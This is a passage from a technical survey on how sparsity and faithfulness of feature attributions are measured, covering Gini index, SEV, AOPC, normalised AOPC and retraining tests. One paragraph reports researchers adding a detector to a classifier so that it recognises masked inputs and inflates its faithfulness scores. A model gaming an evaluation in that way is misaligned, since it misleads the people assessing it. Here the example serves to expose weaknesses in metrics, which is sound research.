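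None of the criteria concerns which features hold the attribution. Rearranging the scores among the features doesn't change the result of any measure that Hurley and Rickard tested. As *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* points out, a map concentrated on the object and a map concentrated on a few noise pixels can have similar values.

### Four changes that leave the model alone

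The measured sparsity of a model's attributions can change substantially even when the model's dependence on its input does not. The figures below come from applying the formulas to small made-up attribution profiles, not from published experiments.

| Change | Gini before | Gini after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 gains four features that it ignores | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
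| x3 in f2 becomes two equal tokens | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Min-max scaling of (0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Min-max scaling of (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Sixteen pixels scored as four regions, then enlarged | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

**Ignored features.** Suppose that the form for each chest scan gains four fields that f1 does not use. They score zero, and the Gini index of f1 rises from 0.25 to 0.625, above the 0.55 of f2 on the shorter form. In general, if only n of N features have non-zero scores and their own Gini index is G, the index for the whole profile is

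1 − (n/N)(1 − G)

With 96 ignored features added, f1's index would reach 0.97. A long prompt full of text that the model ignores has the same effect. Length alone does not change the index, because by Cloning the index stays the same if the extra features have the same spread of scores as the old ones. Ignored features don't change top-k mass when k is fixed, but they can when k is a percentage. The top quarter of f1's four features is one feature, with 40 per cent of the attribution. If four ignored features are added, the top quarter is two features, with 70 per cent.

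The encoding of the data can make attributions sparse regardless of the model. In the Mushroom dataset, which Chalasani and colleagues used, 22 categorical properties become 120 columns, one for each possible value. Each mushroom has one value per property, so 22 columns contain ones and the other 98 contain zeros. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients must give those 98 columns a score of zero, so the Gini index of the attributions is at least 1 − 22/120, or about 0.82.

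Chalasani and colleagues noticed this problem, so they report how much a change in training raises the index rather than the index itself. This removes the fixed part of the distortion, but by the formula above, every difference is still multiplied by n/N. The gap between f1 and f2 is 0.30 with four features and falls to 0.15 when four ignored features are added to both models. An improvement of 0.06 on one dataset may therefore reflect as large a change in sparsity as an improvement of 0.17 on another. Calculating the index only over the features that differ from the baseline would avoid both effects.

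If a tokenizer splits the word with 0.7 of f2's attribution into two tokens of 0.35, the index falls from 0.55 to 0.38. The effect depends on which word is split and how its attribution is divided. Splitting the word with 0.1 into two equal tokens raises the index to 0.62, while splitting every word equally in two leaves it at 0.55, because this is the same as Cloning followed by Scaling. If the word with 0.7 is split into tokens that score 0.7 and 0, the index rises to 0.64. It would therefore be wrong to correct for tokenization by assuming that more tokens always raise the index or always lower it. Adding up the scores within each word before computing the index, as ABLE does, avoids the problem.

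**Min-max scaling** subtracts the smallest score from every score, which is Rising Tide in reverse, and then divides by the range. For non-negative scores that sum to 1, with a smallest score of m, the Gini index rises from G to G/(1 − Nm). The nearly even profile (0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1), and its index is five times as high. The profile (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) already has a zero, so its index does not change. This second profile is the sparser of the two before scaling, but the first is sparser afterwards. The effect should be smaller for methods that leave at least one feature close to zero, as a gradient map over thousands of pixels usually does. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores does not change the index.

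**Coarse regions.** Scoring regions instead of pixels can make an attribution map look sparser. For example, suppose a linear model has 16 input pixels in four regions of four. Each pixel in the first region has a weight of 0.25. In each of the other three regions, two pixels have a weight of 0.1 and two have −0.1. With all the pixels on and an all-zero baseline, the absolute pixel scores have a Gini index of 0.20. Occluding whole regions gives the scores (1, 0, 0, 0), because the small weights cancel, and the index rises to 0.75. It stays at 0.75 when each region's score is copied to its four pixels, so the enlarged map has almost four times the index of the pixel map for the same model.

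Both maps are correct, since the model depends on those pixels individually but not on the regions as wholes. Either map can have the higher index. If the whole attribution lay on one of the 16 pixels, the pixel map would have an index of 0.94 and the region map 0.75.

Resolution can also affect two real models differently. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) calculated the Gini index of attribution maps at a series of coarser scales. The index stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP but changed more for variants trained to resist adversarial images, so a comparison of those models at one resolution may not hold at another.

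### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Several other properties of a model are also called sparsity. *Weight sparsity* is the share of a network's weights that are zero. In a model with a single layer it leads directly to sparse attributions. For any model whose output is a function of one weighted sum, Chalasani and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives

aᵢ = [f(x) − f(b)] · (xᵢ − bᵢ)wᵢ / Σⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ)wⱼ

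so that a feature with a weight of zero scores zero. In a deeper network no single weight belongs to a pixel. Each pixel affects the output through many paths, and deleting a large part of the weights may still leave every pixel with some influence.

Their experiments fit this account. They compared training with an L1 penalty and adversarial training. An L1 penalty increases with the total absolute size of a model's weights, which drives many of them to zero. Adversarial training alters each training example by at most ε per feature to maximize the model's error. In single-layer models, this tends to shrink the weights of features whose link with the label is weak compared with ε. The table shows the rise in the average Gini index of integrated gradients, relative to ordinary training.

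| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Mushroom | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.022 |

For logistic regression, the penalty on weights makes attributions about as sparse as adversarial training does, but it has little effect on the deep networks. The two methods also differ in how much accuracy they lose, by about one percentage point for two of the image datasets, which seems too small to explain the gaps in sparsity. Work on pruned networks, from which researchers have deleted weights, also treats sparse weights and sparse attributions as separate properties. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) measures the Gini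 index of these networks' attribution maps instead of inferring the maps' sparsity from the number of weights that remain.

*Activation sparsity* concerns the units inside a network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, re-expresses a language model's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, and is trained so that most of them are zero for any given input. Researchers in that field, including Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these numbers "features", although they are internal to the model rather than parts of the input. One nonzero number may depend on a whole paragraph, so activations can be sparse even when attribution is spread evenly over the words.

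The same Gini formula can be applied to activations and to attributions, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) applies the index to the activations of agents that learn by trial and error, and finds that agents with higher values tended to perform better. That result is about how a network represents its input, so it doesn't directly support claims about attributions.

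### Decision sparsity

A decision can be simple to explain even if the model uses many features. *Decision sparsity* is the number of features needed to explain one decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures it with the *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV), which requires no attribution scores.

The procedure needs a classifier with two answers, a case that it classifies as positive, and a reference that it classifies as negative, such as the typical values of the negative group. Each of the p features can take either the case's value or the reference's value, which gives 2^p combinations. One can picture these as the corners of a cube with p dimensions, where each step along an edge switches one feature. The search tries all combinations one step away from the start, then all those two steps away, and stops when the classifier's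 answer changes. There are two versions:

- SEV⁺ starts at the reference. It is the smallest number of features that must take the case's values for the answer to become positive.
- SEV⁻ starts at the case. It is the smallest number of features that must take the reference's values for the answer to become negative.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference person has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Changing only the reference person's loan request to the larger amount raises their rating to high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Lowering the applicant's rating takes two changes, the smaller loan request and either the mortgage or the degree, so SEV⁻ is 2.

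The same calculation works for f1 and f2 once their outputs are turned into decisions. Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as a prediction of disease, and the reference is (0, 0, 0, 0). Then x3 alone is enough to change f2's decision in either direction, so both its SEV values are 1. No single feature takes f1 above 0.5 or brings it down from 1 to 0.5, so both its values are 2. If the cut-off is 0.35, x4 alone takes f1 above it, and SEV⁺ is 1 for both models. Moving the cut-off changes decision sparsity but not attribution sparsity, because the models' attribution profiles, with Gini indices of 0.25 and 0.55, stay the same.

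Sun and colleagues tested four kinds of model on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, and found average SEV⁺ values between 1.00 and 1.10 and average SEV⁻ values between 1.29 and 1.74. Three of the four used up to all 20 features. But the average SEV⁻ was higher, about 4, for boosted trees on a dataset of home-equity loans.

They also separated decision sparsity from weight sparsity, using four versions of logistic regression on a dataset about income:

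| Training | Zero coefficients | Average SEV⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| L2 penalty, on squared weights | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Two methods that directly reduce SEV⁺ | 0% | 1.00 |

The models with no zero coefficients had the simplest decisions. Sun and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy from this training, so a low value may reflect what the developers optimised and reveal little about the task.

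Attribution scores do not always lead to the shortest explanation. For boosted trees that predict reoffending from seven features, Sun and colleagues switched features to their reference values in order of their SHAP or LIME scores. On average, they had to switch about half the features to change the prediction, more than the minimum that SEV⁻ found. In a linear model with one shared reference, switching the highest-scored features first always changes the prediction in the fewest switches. In the trees, however, features interact, and SHAP and LIME may also have used a different reference.

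The main weakness of SEV is that its value can change with the typical person chosen as the reference. It also switches features without regard to how they depend on each other, so it can build impossible cases, such as someone with no offences as a minor but several juvenile convictions. A restricted version leaves out features that no applicant can change, such as age. With age and sex excluded, 34 per cent of one linear model's positive predictions had no explanation, because no permitted combination of features changed the prediction. Sun and colleagues intend SEV mainly for tables with meaningful columns. It would be harder to apply to a language model's prompt, which has no obvious typical value for each word.

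### What to report with a sparsity figure

The attribution method can matter more than the model. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) trained neural networks and boosted trees to predict diamond prices from nine features, and averaged the results over five random seeds. A higher sparseness score in their study means more concentrated attributions.

| Method | Neural network | Boosted trees |
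|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.790 | 0.787 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 0.613 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.436 | 0.544 |

The neural network's sparsity score changes by up to 0.35 when the method changes, but by at most 0.13 when the model does. The two models look equally sparse with LIME, while the trees are clearly sparser with the Shapley methods. Sithakoul and colleagues expected LIME to score high because it fits a sparse linear model. A method's sparsity also doesn't show that it is faithful. In *NObSP* (2026), the sparsest method tested on image networks scored lowest on a faithfulness test.

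The choice of target also changes measured sparsity. The two classifiers described earlier give identical probabilities, but their profiles for the "disease" logit are (2, 0) and (2, 5), with Gini indices of 0.50 and 0.21. If the target is the difference between the "disease" and "healthy" logits, both classifiers have a Gini index of 0.50.

A poor baseline can make a profile sparser by hiding features the model uses. When the blank scan carries the hospital's mark, f2 loses its largest score, and its index rises from 0.55 to 0.58. *GANMEX* (2020) reports that integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave attributions about as sparse as those of the best methods, and suggests this may be partly because the baseline wrongly hid key features.

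If the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the Gini index of their absolute values approaches √2 − 1, or about 0.41, as the number of features grows. A long profile with an index of 0.4 may therefore contain no information about the model.

Readers can interpret a sparsity figure only if they also know which units were scored, how many units each input had, how many of those could score above zero, whether and how the scores were rescaled, the attribution method and its baseline, and the target. For a language model, it might be enough to report an average Gini index of 0.6 over the words in questions of 40 to 60 words, and to describe the scores and the target. The scores could be unscaled absolute values from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, and the target could be the difference between the logits of the correct answer and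 its closest rival.

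## Why raw faithfulness scores favour models that use few features

A sparse profile is informative about a model only if it is also faithful. The most common tests of faithfulness remove features and record how far the output falls. If a profile ranks the features correctly, removing the highest-scored ones should lower the output quickly, and removing the lowest-scored ones should hardly change it. These tests work reasonably well for comparing two attribution methods on one model, but they are much less reliable for comparing two models, because the fall in output also depends on how many features each model uses.

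### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a number for image classifiers. They replaced small regions of a photograph with random values, starting with the region that the attribution map scored highest, and averaged the fall in the classifier's output over all steps. They called the result the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. For an input x with N features and an order of removal r, the version now common for text is

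AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i features in r) ]

where i runs from 1 to N. Removing a feature usually means putting a baseline value, such as a mask token, in its place.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two best-known scores of this kind in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. *Comprehensiveness* is the AOPC when features are removed from the highest-scored down, and a higher value counts as more faithful. *Sufficiency* is the AOPC when they are removed from the lowest-scored up, and a lower value counts as more faithful. The target class is always the one the model predicted for the full input, even if the prediction changes as words are removed.

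The table works through both scores for f1 and f2, using their exact profiles. Each entry is the total fall in output so far.

| Features removed | f1, highest first | f2, highest first | f1, lowest first | f2, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

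So f2 has better comprehensiveness, 0.90 against 0.75, and better sufficiency, 0.35 against 0.50. Both profiles are perfectly faithful, so a pure measure of faithfulness would score them equally. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) use these two models as an example in *Normalized AOPC*, and conclude that f2 scores better simply because it relies on fewer features. They grant that relying on few features may be desirable in a model, but want researchers to measure it separately, with entropy.

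The exact numbers depend on conventions that differ between papers, but the concentrated model scores better under all of those described here. Samek and colleagues also count the step before any removal, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60 for f1 and 0.72 for f2. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) defines sufficiency by keeping only the top k features, which gives 0.25 for f1 and 0.10 for f2 when averaged over k from 1 to 4. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.

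### The Gini index inside both scores

For a linear model like f1 or f2, the connection with sparsity is exact. The first feature to go counts in all N steps, the second in N − 1 steps, and the last in only one. Comprehensiveness is therefore a weighted sum of the scores, with the largest weight on the largest score. The Gini index is also a weighted sum of ranked scores, and combining the two formulas gives

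comprehensiveness = (1 + 1/N + G) / 2

sufficiency = (1 + 1/N − G) / 2

for exact, non-negative scores that sum to 1. Gini indices of 0.25 and 0.55 give the values in the table, and the difference between a model's two scores is the Gini index itself.

When linear models are compared using exact attributions, sparser attributions and higher comprehensiveness both reflect reliance on fewer features, so the higher score doesn't independently confirm that the sparse attributions are trustworthy. The formulas don't hold exactly for deep networks, but a network that depends on few words will still tend to change its answer after fewer deletions than one that depends on many.

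A wrong profile for one model can score higher than a correct profile for another. Suppose an attribution method ranks x4 above x3 in f2, misidentifying the feature the model depends on most. Removing the features in the ranked order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The comprehensiveness is therefore 0.775, which is still higher than the 0.75 for f1's perfect profile.

Even within one model, these scores don't measure whether a profile's concentration is correct, because they depend only on the order of the features. The profile (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) ranks f2's features correctly, so it has the same comprehensiveness as the exact profile, 0.90, but its Gini index is 0.25 instead of 0.55.

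Sparsity itself is also not a sign of faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) degraded explanations by known amounts and checked whether six quality measures ranked the intact versions higher. The measures of sparseness and complexity (the entropy of the attribution) ranked the degraded ones higher.

Comparing the score with that of a random order doesn't remove the bias. For both f1 and f2, random orders average an AOPC of 0.625. The exact profiles score 0.125 and 0.275 higher, which is half the Gini index in each case. Samek and colleagues plotted their results relative to random orders and found a related effect between datasets. AOPC was higher for ImageNet photographs than for two collections of scenes, and the gap between attribution methods and random order was also larger. One reason they gave was that cluttered scenes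 contain evidence almost everywhere.

Soft versions of the faithfulness scores have the same bias. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of each token's vector with a probability that depends on the token's attribution score. This avoids the unfamiliar inputs that deleting whole tokens creates. If each feature in f1 and f2 is removed with probability equal to its exact score aᵢ, the expected fall in output is Σaᵢ², which is 0.30 for f1 and 0.54 for f2.

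### Confidence

Raw scores also depend on the model's confidence. Hsia and colleagues point out that if a model gives its predicted class a probability of c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c, because the probability can't fall below zero. A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer can score at most 0.6.

A change in a model's confidence can make one score look worse and the other look better. Halving every coefficient of f2 leaves its ranking and its Gini index unchanged, but it lowers comprehensiveness from 0.90 to 0.45, which looks worse, and sufficiency from 0.35 to 0.175, which looks better.

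In an early attempt to judge networks by their attribution maps, Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that AOPC correlated with performance over the course of training. They suggested that well-trained networks capture the relevant structures in an image, whereas poorly trained ones rely on its global statistics. The correlation may also arise because networks usually become more confident during training, so their outputs can fall further, which raises AOPC. Samek and colleagues left a thorough study of the relationship to later work.

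One could instead measure the fall in log-probability, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* does. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 then counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.01, so a confident model no longer has an automatic advantage. But log-probabilities have no lower bound, so a few inputs on which a model's probability drops almost to zero can dominate its average score.

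### Interactions between features

The number of features a model uses is not the only property that affects these scores. Edin and colleagues give two further models:

OR model = 0.7(x1 or x2) + 0.3(x3 or x4)

AND model = 0.7(x1 and x2) + 0.3(x3 and x4)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the OR model, either feature of a pair is enough, so the output falls only when both are removed. Removing x1 and x2 first lowers the output fastest, with total falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 after each removal. Removing one feature from each pair, then the second feature of the less important pair, lowers it slowest, with total falls of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0.

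In the AND model, removing either feature of a pair removes the pair's whole contribution. Removing x1 first and x3 second gives cumulative falls in output of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0 over the four removals. Removing x3 and x4 first gives 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0.

These orders give the attainable limits of AOPC for f1 and f2. The limits are the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the exact profiles.

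| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| f2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.275 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.275 |

Even the worst explanation of the AND model has better comprehensiveness than the best explanation of the OR model. For sufficiency it is the other way round. Sparsity can't explain this, because both models have the same Shapley profile, (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15). Edin and colleagues expect similar effects in deep networks, where activation functions and attention make features interact.

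### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the formula in their pseudocode. The equation in their main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which appears to be a mistake because the best possible order would then score 0 and the worst −1.

The exact profile of f1 has a normalised comprehensiveness of (0.75 − 0.50)/0.25 = 1, and that of f2 has (0.90 − 0.35)/0.55 = 1. Both have a normalised sufficiency of 0, the best possible value. The wrong profile of f2, which ranks x4 above x3, has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.77. This is lower than the value for f1's exact profile, although its raw score was higher.

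The limits are hard to find. The exact version of NAOPC tries every order of removal, and although four features have only 24 orders, 12 features have about 479 million. Edin and colleagues describe this as taking one run of the model per order, but fewer runs would be enough, because many orders pass through the same partly masked inputs. Since 12 features have only 4,096 of these inputs, a program could run the model once on each and then find the best and worst orders from the stored outputs. With 30 features, though, even this would take more than a billion runs.

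For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps only the most promising orders at each step. It first tries each feature as the first to be removed and keeps the B orders with the largest total fall so far, where B is the beam size. It then extends each of these orders by every remaining feature, keeps the best B again, and repeats until all the features are removed. A second search keeps the orders with the smallest totals and finds the lower limit.

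The computation needed grows with B · N², where B is the beam size and N is the number of features. With a beam size of 5 on an A100 graphics processor, BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, took about a minute for an input of 100 features and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. Edin and colleagues expect the computation to grow in proportion to model size, so a model with 7 billion parameters might need about an hour for 100 features.

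### Rankings before and after normalisation

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public language models with between 66 million and 124 million parameters. The models were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained on one of five datasets. Three of these, Yelp, IMDB and SST-2, are used to classify reviews as positive or negative. AG-News is used to classify news articles by topic, and SNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers applied eight attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME, occlusion and DecompX, a method designed for transformers.

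The limits differed widely between models. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 features, which were short enough to search exhaustively, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare rankings by raw AOPC with rankings by NAOPC on longer texts. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they order half of all pairs differently.

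| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation hardly affects the ranking of attribution methods within a model, where the correlation is never below 0.81. Any two methods share the same limits on a single input, so their ranking there stays the same, but it can change when scores are averaged over many inputs because those with a narrow range count for more after normalisation.

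The ranking of models changes more, but unevenly. On the three review datasets, the comprehensiveness rankings stay much the same, but the sufficiency rankings change a good deal. On SNLI, the sufficiency ranking doesn't change at all. The lowest figure, 0.25 for AG-News, is based on only three models, so the ranking under each attribution method depends on just three pairs. The experiment shows that raw scores can rank models wrongly, but it can't show how often.

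Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies, all from leading venues, that compared raw AOPC between models. Five proposed ways to train more interpretable models, for example by making them robust to adversarial changes. Two taught models to explain their answers, one designed a self-explaining architecture, and three examined explanation methods in different settings, such as on unfamiliar data. The use of raw AOPC puts these studies' conclusions in doubt, but Edin and colleagues did not rerun the studies, so the conclusions have not been refuted.

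The studies of training seem the most vulnerable to this bias. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training made attributions sparser, and by the formulas above, greater sparsity can raise comprehensiveness without making the explanations more faithful. One of the eleven studies also uses sparse contrastive coding to make networks interpretable. If such training makes a model rely on fewer words, its raw scores should improve whether or not its explanations become more faithful.

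### Long texts

Normalisation changed the rankings more on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because a long text contains many words that the model ignores. Removing an ignored word has no effect, so if an attribution ranks the words well, the model's output soon falls as far as it will and stays there for most of the steps. Comprehensiveness then approaches 1 and sufficiency approaches 0 for every model.

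This happens with the linear models f1 and f2. If each is given 96 extra features, which it ignores, comprehensiveness is 0.990 for f1 and 0.996 for f2, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006.

This reassurance applies only if the average covers every step. For long texts, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* removes only the top 1 to 5 per cent of tokens to keep the number of runs manageable. Applying the same cut-offs to the outputs of the two enlarged linear models gives 0.80 for f1 and 0.92 for f2, a gap of 0.12, which is almost as large as the original.

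### Where normalisation falls short

NAOPC divides by the range between the limits. For linear models with non-negative scores that sum to 1, this range is the Gini index, so it is smallest when the scores are spread most evenly across features. A linear model with four equal scores has an AOPC of 0.625 whatever the feature order, so its NAOPC is 0/0, which is undefined.

Normalisation is more misleading when the scores are nearly equal. Suppose a linear model has the profile (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), with limits of 0.6175 and 0.6325. If a method swaps the first two features, whose effects on the output differ by only 0.01, its normalised comprehensiveness falls from 1 to 0.83. Swapping f2's top two features, which differ by 0.5, lowers it to 0.77. The raw score favours models that use few features, while the normalised score can penalise trivial errors in models that use many. Reporting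 the range alongside NAOPC would help. Averaging the numerators and the ranges separately before dividing would also keep inputs with a tiny range from dominating.

Beam search can introduce another error. Edin and colleagues increased the beam size until the limits stopped changing. A size of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000. At a given length, the larger beam takes 200 times as much computation. They speculate that in AG-News several words must be removed together before the output changes.

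In the OR model, for example, no single removal lowers the output, so a search with a beam size of 1 must choose its first feature arbitrarily. If it chooses x3, it next removes x4, which immediately lowers the output by 0.3, and it estimates the upper limit as 0.40 instead of 0.60. The correct order of features would then have a normalised comprehensiveness of 3.7. A value above 1 is a clear warning that the beam was too small, but a poor attribution method could score below 1, leaving the error undetected.

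Interactions can also affect the score after normalisation, even if the search is exact. The AND model reaches its upper limit of 0.925 only if x1 or x2 goes first and x3 or x4 goes second. But x1 and x2 are interchangeable, so they get the same Shapley value and both go ahead of x3 and x4. This order has an AOPC of 0.85 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.73. On the OR model, the same Shapley profile scores a perfect 1. The profile divides the output correctly in both cases, so the 0.27 difference comes from the models and not from an error in the attribution method.

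Edin and colleagues found a larger gap between two real models, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB and compared on the longer Yelp reviews. The best attribution method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on RoBERTa. Every other method also did substantially worse on RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently. The AND model is consistent with this explanation, but it also suggests a less worrying one, that the upper limit for RoBERTa comes from an order no sensible attribution method would produce. The researchers did not examine the networks' internals, so the cause is still unknown.

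A model's reaction to masked text may also explain part of such gaps. Hsia and colleagues showed how much this reaction can affect scores by adding a detector to a BERT classifier of film reviews. The modified system kept the same predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews, but gave the predicted class a probability of zero when the detector recognised a review with its highlighted words removed. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention. Even randomly chosen highlights reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unaltered classifier. NAOPC calculates its limits from the same kind of masked text, so it isn't designed to separate this behaviour from the model's ordinary use of words.

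*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers from a language model affects faithfulness and confidence calibration. It still measures faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although each pruned network is a new model with its own limits. If pruning makes a network less confident, its raw comprehensiveness may fall even if LIME ranks the words as accurately as before. To rule this out, a study would have to find the limits for each network, or at least report the average confidence on full and fully masked inputs alongside the scores.

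## Other tests of faithfulness and how far each works across models

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and NAOPC all depend on a model's output for inputs with parts missing. If the model was not trained on such inputs, its output may fall because the missing words mattered, or only because the gaps made the input unfamiliar. Two models can also respond differently to the same gaps, in which case a deletion test partly compares how sensitive they are to missing input.

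*Robust Infidelity* (2023) gives an example in which a symbol for unknown words replaces every word of a five-word text except "and" and "words". A classifier still gives the text an 86 per cent probability of being positive. That figure reflects how this classifier handles nearly empty text, and another might handle it differently. The paper examines eight BERT and RoBERTa classifiers across four datasets and reports that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently on masked text.

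Comprehensiveness also depends on how words are removed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied language models that answer a question in one step, by giving each option a probability. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing each removed word with a mask symbol, instead of deleting it, lowered the best method's comprehensiveness from 0.66 to 0.60 but raised that of a random order from 0.20 to 0.30. The symbol probably disturbs the model wherever it appears, so any order of removal gets some unearned credit. This credit would be larger for models that the symbol disturbs more.

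### Retraining, training with masks and softer removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the highest-scored features from all training and test inputs, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Inputs with gaps are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them. But Shanklin and colleagues distinguish ROAR from other tests because it intervenes on the model itself, and the retrained model may use different features from the original model, which the profile describes.

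Suppose the shadow x1 and the hospital's mark x3 always occur together. The exact profile of f2 assigns 0.7 to the mark. If ROAR deletes the mark from every scan, the new model can learn to use the shadow instead and lose no accuracy, so a correct profile looks worthless. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the others lack, which depends on the data as much as on the model. When two architectures are compared, the result also depends on how well each learns from damaged inputs. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If an attribution map outlines a bird, deleting the highest-scored pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

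An alternative is to train a model on masked inputs before explaining it, so that the profile and the test concern the same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this by masking a random share of the words, from none to all, during fine-tuning. A statistical check for unfamiliar inputs consistently accepted the masked texts only for models trained this way. As the paper acknowledges, such a check can detect an unfamiliar input but can never prove that an input is familiar.

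*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this kind of training in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a given set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in this way. A fair comparison would need both models to meet the training condition, which rules out most pairs of models that were never trained with masks.

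For image networks, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) introduced a score for comparing models. The test deletes one part of the image at a time and keeps the resulting images within the network's training domain. The paper ranked 23 attribution methods and found that networks designed to be explainable scored far higher than standard ones, although this score traded off against accuracy. Like occlusion, a test based on single deletions misses redundant features. In the OR model, no single deletion changes the output, so the test has nothing to compare the profile with. A network with many backup features may score badly for the same reason.

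*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) keeps the original model but blanks out only parts of each word's vector, in scores called soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. Both scores also divide the result by the fall in output from the full input to an empty one, following earlier work that sought a fairer comparison between models. This corrects for confidence but not for concentration. In f1 and f2 the full fall is 1, so the division changes nothing and f2 keeps its advantage. The partly blanked vectors may also be closer to what some models saw in training than others, because they resemble the effect of dropout on word vectors, which only some models use in training.

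### Correlation tests

A profile makes predictions. If three words score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, removing all three should lower the output by 0.6. Correlation tests remove many random sets S of n features and calculate

correlation over S of [ Σ_{i in S} aᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) ]

*Faithfulness correlation*, which failed to separate the methods in the vision benchmark, uses feature sets of one size. The *sensitivity-n* test repeats the calculation for many sizes, n. Ancona and colleagues varied n from one feature to about 80 per cent of the features, used 100 random sets for each n, and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs.

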